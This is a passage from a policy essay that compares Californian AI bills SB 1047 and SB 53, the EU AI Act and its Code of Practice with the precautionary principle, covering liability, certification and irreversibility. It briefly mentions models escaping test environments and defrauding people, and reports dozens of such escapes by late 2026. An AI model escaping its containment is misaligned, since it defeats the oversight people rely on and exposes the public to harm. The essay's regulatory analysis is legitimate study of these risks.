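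Trout suggests instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on their risk. In this example, a company would pay $1 billion in advance, which the government could spend on safety. The scheme does not depend on anyone being able to pay $1 trillion later, but officials would still have to estimate the 0.1% probability. A premium that developers must pay before releasing a model is an ex ante rule rather than a remedy after harm, and officials could charge more for models that cannot be recalled.

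### SB 813 and certified developers

Ball proposes that private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks ordinary tort law handles these claims badly, because most cases end without a trial and juries award very different sums for similar harms. But Ball accepts that a company should probably face liability if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people.

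California's SB 813 also relies on independent organisations to assess models. An early version would similarly have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. Even without such a defence, passing an independent assessment could help a developer persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

Verified audits can catch carelessness before anyone is hurt, but unlike insurance, they do not add to the money available for victims. If an assessor wrongly approved the nerve-agent model in the earlier example, legal protection for the developer could leave victims with nobody to sue except the attacker. This protection is harder to justify for an open-weight model, because nobody could recall the model after a mistaken approval. A legislature could require certification before an open release without limiting the developer's liability in return.

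### What the laws leave to ordinary tort law

SB 53 has no penalty for causing harm as such, and it leaves all compensation to other laws. If a developer wrote a weak framework, followed it, described its risks honestly and reported on time, it would owe nothing under SB 53 after an attack that killed thousands. Victims would have to show that the developer was liable under ordinary tort law.

That law also has to deal with harms from models below the compute threshold and most harms outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, such as a single death after a conversation with a chatbot, or a series of thefts that never amounts to one large incident. SB 1047 would also have left most of these harms to other laws, although it would have let the Attorney General seek damages when a covered developer's violation hurt someone.

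In the EU, the Product Liability Directive lets injured people seek compensation regardless of how the AI Act defines systemic risk. Contracts and national tort law still mostly govern damage to business property and purely financial losses, such as a customer's lost sales.

Tort law may provide no remedy for some of these harms. A gradual loss of trust in public debate is hard to sue over because no one person can show what they lost or which model caused it. Suing can also cost more than a victim lost. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to steal $10,000 from each of 1,000 people, and each lawsuit would cost $50,000, no victim has a financial reason to sue alone. They could share the cost by suing together, but they would still have to show that the developer, and not just the thief, was responsible.

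## Whether the laws apply the test of "serious or irreversible damage"

Fines and damages cannot compensate for every loss, so lawmakers sometimes want to prevent a loss before anyone is sure that it will happen. The precautionary principle in environmental law allows governments to act against a danger before science has confirmed it. Its most quoted version treats irreversible damage as a reason to act early even if the damage is not especially large. Neither the Californian texts nor the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models quote that version, though they could still apply its test.

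### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

The quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a non-binding statement that governments adopted at a conference in Rio de Janeiro. It calls on states to take a "precautionary approach" to protecting the environment, according to their capabilities. The test has three parts:

- There is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage".
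- Scientists are not fully certain about the threat.
- Cost-effective measures could prevent the damage.

When all three are present, a government may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone the measures. It may still refuse to act for other reasons, such as that a measure would cost too much or would not work. The principle also does not require companies to prove that their activities are safe.

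Damage can pass the first part of the test by being either serious or irreversible. Suppose a dam would wipe out a flower that grows in a single valley. Nobody would be hurt and few people would notice, but the threat could pass because the loss would be permanent. An oil spill from which a coast would recover in ten years could also pass, because it is serious. Neither threat would qualify if the test said "and" instead of "or".

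Besides precaution, the declaration calls for laws on liability and compensation, environmental impact assessments before harmful projects, and immediate notice to other states of emergencies that may affect their environment. Incident reports and damages for AI harms therefore resemble these measures more than the precaution in Principle 15. SB 53 has no equivalent of the duty to warn other states.

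### The European Union's version

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases the EU's environmental policy on the precautionary principle but does not define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) provides guidelines that extend it to human, animal and plant health. A Commission press release described the principle's scope as "far wider than the environment field".

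The EU's trigger differs from Rio's. Authorities may act if a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern that dangerous effects would be inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen. The damage does not have to be irreversible, but scientists should assess reversibility as one aspect of severity, along with the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and how late it appears. A permanent effect therefore counts as more severe, but its permanence is not a separate reason to act.

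The possible measures range from funding research or informing the public to a total ban. They should be proportionate and consistent with measures in similar fields. Authorities should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, and review the measures as evidence improves. Where a product needs official approval before sale, the company has to show that the product is safe. For other products, authorities may require a producer to show this in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

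Two of the guidelines would be relevant to open-weight models if the European Commission applied them to AI. One is that authorities should not treat different situations in the same way without an objective reason. A rule that sets the same conditions for hosted and downloadable models might need such a reason. The other concerns dangers that appear long after exposure. The Commission wrote that nobody can reduce these "except at the time of exposure". It was referring to effects that emerge ten or twenty years later, but a developer similarly has a last chance to act before it publishes a model's weights.

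The EU's courts require some scientific basis for precautionary measures. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic from animal feed because it feared that resistance would spread to people, and the drug's maker, Pfizer, sued. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a review of the case law, the court did not require conclusive evidence but ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Before acting, the authorities had to assess how likely and how serious the harm was.

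Under that standard, a precautionary measure must rest on some testing or analysis. A test in which a model guided novices through most of the steps to make a nerve agent could support such a measure, even if nobody had made the agent.

### Sunstein's principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle and rejects strong ones. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) put the Rio Declaration among the weak versions, which hold that a lack of decisive evidence is not a reason to refuse to regulate. The strong versions place the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

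Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version "leads in no directions at all", because every choice carries some risk, including the choice to do nothing. A ban on publishing powerful models would prevent some misuse, but it might also deprive hospitals of a tool that finds flaws in their software. A rule against creating any unproven risk would forbid both imposing the ban and declining to impose it.

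In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed two narrower principles as an alternative. The first is that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should keep open the option of preventing it later, and accept whatever society loses by waiting. The second is that they should take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic.

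An invented example shows how the first principle works. Suppose that publishing a model's weights today would bring $300 million in benefits but carry a 2% chance of enabling a $10 billion disaster. Hosting the model for a year first would reduce the benefits to $250 million, but the developer could prevent a disaster during that year and would discover any danger before it ended.

Publish now: $300 million − (2% × $10 billion) = $100 million

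Host for a year, then publish only if safe: 98% × $250 million = $245 million

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting a year is worth $145 million more, because the developer can decide not to publish if it finds that the model is dangerous. If the developer learned nothing in that year, waiting would be worth only $50 million and publishing now would be better. On these figures, waiting is better if a year of study would catch at least slightly more than a quarter of dangerous models. The case for delay therefore depends on how much the developer would learn as well as on the size of the possible disaster.

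The second principle does not depend on learning. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay unjustifiably when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future. The third reason is the difference between risk, where people can estimate the probability, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The 2% in the example above is a risk, but nobody may be able to give a defensible probability that a model will escape its developer's control.

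Sunstein attached a warning to each principle. The first is that regulating may cause irreversible harm, just as not regulating may. For example, if a long delay to open-weight models let one company gain lasting dominance of the market, lawmakers might not be able to restore competition. The second is that eliminating the worst case can create more serious problems than it solves.

The word "irreversible" has several meanings. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, pointed out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. The word can also mean that a decision removes future flexibility, which is close to the question of whether a model can be recalled, or that a loss is unique and irreplaceable, which is close to the question of whether damage can be repaired.

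### Where the words appear in the AI laws

A search for "irreversible", "reverse" and "precaution", and close variants of them, finds few uses in provisions that restrain the developers of frontier models:

| Text | Wording | Location | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None | None | None |
| SB 53 | "reasonable precaution" | Legislative finding | Explains the law's purpose |
| SB 53 | "all necessary precautions" | Duty on a state office | Keeps companies' reports confidential |
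| AI Act | "serious and irreversible disruption" | Definition of a serious incident | Helps decide which events providers report |
| AI Act | Whether people can reverse an AI system's outputs | Rules for high-risk systems | Does not apply to general-purpose models as such |
| Code of Practice | "Precautionary Principle" | Recital | Guides how companies identify risks |
| Code of Practice | "Difficult or impossible to reverse" | Appendix | One of six contributing characteristics of a systemic risk |
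| Code of Practice | "serious and irreversible disruption" | Reporting commitment | Sets a two-day deadline |

SB 1047 does not use the phrase "serious or irreversible damage." Irreparable injury would still have mattered when the Attorney General asked a court for an injunction, but only because of California's general law on injunctions.

SB 53 mentions two precautions but requires only one, which is that the state protect confidential reports. The other appears in a finding, one of the opening statements that explain the legislature's reasons.

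The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible, which is narrower than the test of "serious or irreversible damage" in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. The definition also applies after the disruption has happened, whereas Principle 15 concerns threats.

The EU AI Act includes tests of reversibility in its rules on high-risk systems. Before the Commission adds a new use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider how easily people could correct or reverse the system's outcomes. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Under Article 60, a company that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions before release must ensure that people can reverse and disregard the system's decisions.

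The Act's drafters therefore knew how to write such a test, but they did not include one in Article 55, which sets the duties for the most capable models, or in the criteria for deciding which models those are. Recital 112 comes closest, by raising the concern that some measures are harder to carry out after an open release.

### Uncertainty and irreversibility in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code is the only one of these texts to name the precautionary principle. In a recital, signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly where the lack or quality of scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment" of a systemic risk.

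The wording of the Code's recital closely resembles EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the 2000 communication, which refers to data that "do not permit a complete evaluation of the risk". According to the summary, authorities may then stop a product's distribution or order its withdrawal. The recital leads to a much milder measure, which is that companies should take current trends in the adoption and development of models into account when they identify systemic risks.

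For example, if models' scores on a hacking test had doubled every six months, a company would have to consider the danger of that trend continuing, even if its present model scored poorly. But the recital would not require the company to delay the model's release, and it does not mention irreversible damage.

Other parts of the Code give uncertainty more practical weight. Another recital says that companies will often need state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk by simpler means. The Code's safety margin also allows for uncertainty. A company that cannot find qualified outside evaluators must account for the lack of outside tests when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under these provisions, a company that knows less about its model should find it harder to justify a release.

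The Code deals with irreversibility in an appendix on the nature of systemic risks. It first gives three essential characteristics, which come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It then gives six contributing characteristics. The risk may:

- grow with a model's capabilities;
- grow with the number of people the model reaches;
- materialise faster than people can respond;
- set off other risks or chain reactions;
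- be difficult or impossible to reverse;
- let a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

A risk is difficult or impossible to reverse if it creates lasting changes that would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or permanent ones. Damage can therefore qualify even if someone could eventually repair it, as it can under the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports.

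Irreversibility gives a company more reason to identify a risk as systemic, but it is not enough by itself. Suppose a model helped someone poison a small lake and permanently destroy its only population of a rare fish. Rio's test could cover the threat, because the loss would be irreversible. Under the Code, the risk would probably not count as systemic, because it would lack a significant impact on the EU market, which is one of the essential characteristics.

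Irreversibility makes no difference at this stage for the gravest dangers, because signatories must always assess the Code's four specified risks, which include weapons and loss of control. It is more likely to matter for other risks, such as lasting damage to an ecosystem across several countries.

Irreversibility can affect later steps in the process. When a company estimates how severe a risk is and decides whether to accept it, it must use the information it gathered while identifying the risk, so it might rate a permanent harm as more severe. But the European Commission did not include a rule that irreversible risks need a wider safety margin, stronger evidence or a longer wait before release.

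The Code separately requires safeguards to suit how a company releases its model and to withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. One example is to expand access in stages, which can mean not publishing the weights at first. This would follow Sunstein's advice to keep an option open, since the company could study how people used the hosted model before giving up control. But staged access is only an example, and a company can choose other safeguards.

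The Code is less strict in one place because nobody can recall published weights. A company does not have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This makes sense for each model on its own, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. But a single open release ends the commitment for every less capable model.

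### The California Report and what SB 53 took from it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's expert group published in June 2025, warns that without proper safeguards powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". It says that experts disagree about how probable these harms are, but that California will still need to develop ways of governing AI. This is close to the reasoning of Principle 15, because it does not treat scientific uncertainty about a grave threat as a reason not to act.

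The report differs from this test, however, in treating irreversible harm as a kind of severe harm, so it does not suggest that a small but permanent harm would be enough. It also recommends balancing the technology's benefits against its material risks, and does not endorse any particular bill.

The report counts observed harms as evidence, along with predictions from modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing. On this view, a government can base its policy on evidence without waiting for harm to occur. The report also warns that early choices about technology and policy can be hard to change later, so irreversibility matters to lawmakers as well as developers. Once companies have built their businesses around a rule, it may become entrenched even if it is too weak or too strict.

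SB 53's findings borrow heavily from the report, as a comparison of the two texts shows:

| California Report | SB 53's findings |
|---|---|
| Balance benefits against material risks | Kept, in almost the same words |
| "Potentially irreversible harms" | Left out; the findings refer to "catastrophic risks" |
| Evidence includes predictions as well as observed harms | No equivalent statement |
| Early choices have lasting effects | No equivalent statement |
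| Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information increase transparency | Kept, but without third-party evaluations |
| Reports of adverse events help officials monitor AI after release | Kept, as "incident reporting systems" |

The California legislature shows its approach most clearly in the last finding of SB 53, which states that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This ties care to scale, which fits the law's numerical thresholds. Under Principle 15, a developer would also have reason to take more care if a harm was permanent.

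The word "foreseeable" also limits how far SB 53 can respond to uncertainty, because a catastrophic risk must be both foreseeable and material. This standard does not require proof, and a worrying test result could make a risk foreseeable. But a developer could argue that a danger nobody has investigated is neither foreseeable nor material, and the law sets no minimum for how thoroughly the developer must investigate.

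The omission of third-party evaluations is consistent with the law, which does not require outside testing. Independent tests are one of the main ways to reduce uncertainty before a release, so their absence weakens how the law deals with uncertainty, which is the concern of the precautionary principle.

### Newsom's veto message

In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. But he would not accept a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

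The first idea is precautionary. The second can be consistent with it, because analyzing where a technology is heading means forecasting. The Code's recital on precaution relies on the same kind of evidence, and the California Report later supported using forecasts in policymaking. Newsom was therefore not asking the state to wait for deaths before acting.

The Code and the veto message treat incomplete knowledge differently, however. Under the Code, a company should project present trends when the data do not allow a full assessment. In the veto message, the governor counted the lack of such an analysis against the bill. Critics could say that Principle 15 forbids this, since he used missing evidence as a reason to postpone protection.

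That criticism is only partly fair. Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures, and Newsom also argued that SB 1047's size thresholds would miss dangerous small models. A government can reject a measure it thinks will not work without relying on scientific uncertainty. His objection would have been more consistent with precaution if he had proposed a better standard to apply in the meantime. Instead, he asked experts for a report, and SB 53 followed a year later without a release standard.

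California acted before a catastrophe, as he had promised. But its strongest proposals, his recommendations of November 2026, came only after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments.

### Precaution or ordinary product safety

On one reading, these laws apply Rio's test in substance. Legislators acted before any frontier model had caused a catastrophe and while experts still disagreed about the danger. SB 1047's findings refer to what future AI "may" have the potential to do. Even SB 53's disclosure rules could count as precautionary in the EU's sense, because the Commission's guidelines list informing the public as a possible measure.

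The other reading is that the laws apply an ordinary product-safety test, with high thresholds for the size of the harm. SB 1047's main terms, "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", are familiar from accident law. The AI Act regulates products on the EU's internal market, and its legal basis is the treaty's articles on that market and on data protection, not Article 191. Product law also commonly requires action before harm occurs. For example, carmakers have to test brakes before selling a car, and that requirement doesn't depend on the Rio Declaration.

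We can tell the readings apart by changing one feature of a danger and checking whether the developer's duties change. Suppose two models each pose the same chance of $2 billion in damage from a single cyberattack, but one attack would destroy records that nobody can restore, while the other would break equipment that insurers would replace. Neither Californian text sets a different duty for the permanent loss. Under the Code, a company might rate the permanent loss as more severe, but would not have to.

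Suppose the two attacks would cause the same kind of damage, but the company has tested one model thoroughly and the other hardly at all. The Code's safety margin should be wider for the poorly tested model. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. The bill would also have required each developer to assess, in its yearly statement to the Attorney General, the chance that following its safety protocol would not prevent critical harm. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so uncertainty changes the developer's duties only if the framework provides for it.

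| Part of Rio's test | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is irreversible damage enough without great size? | No | No | No |
| Does uncertainty call for more caution? | To some extent | Only if the developer's framework provides for it | Yes, under the Code |
| How does cost limit the duty? | Through "reasonable care" | The developer largely chooses its own measures | Measures must be proportionate to the risk |

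The second reading fits the Californian texts better. California's legislators were taking a precaution when they regulated before a catastrophe, but the duties they wrote for developers depend on the size of the harm and on ordinary ideas of carelessness. The Code goes further by making uncertainty count against release. It takes this from the Rio Declaration's test, but unlike that test, it does not treat irreversibility as sufficient.

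Lawmakers have reasons not to copy the missing part word for word. Every death is irreversible, so a rule that covered all irreversible damage could apply to almost any model that gives medical advice or helps to control a vehicle. Rio's requirement that measures be cost-effective would exclude some of these cases, but developers and officials would have to argue about each one. Sunstein's narrower principle would be easier to apply to a planned release, because it depends on what would be lost by a delay and what the developer could expect to learn from it.
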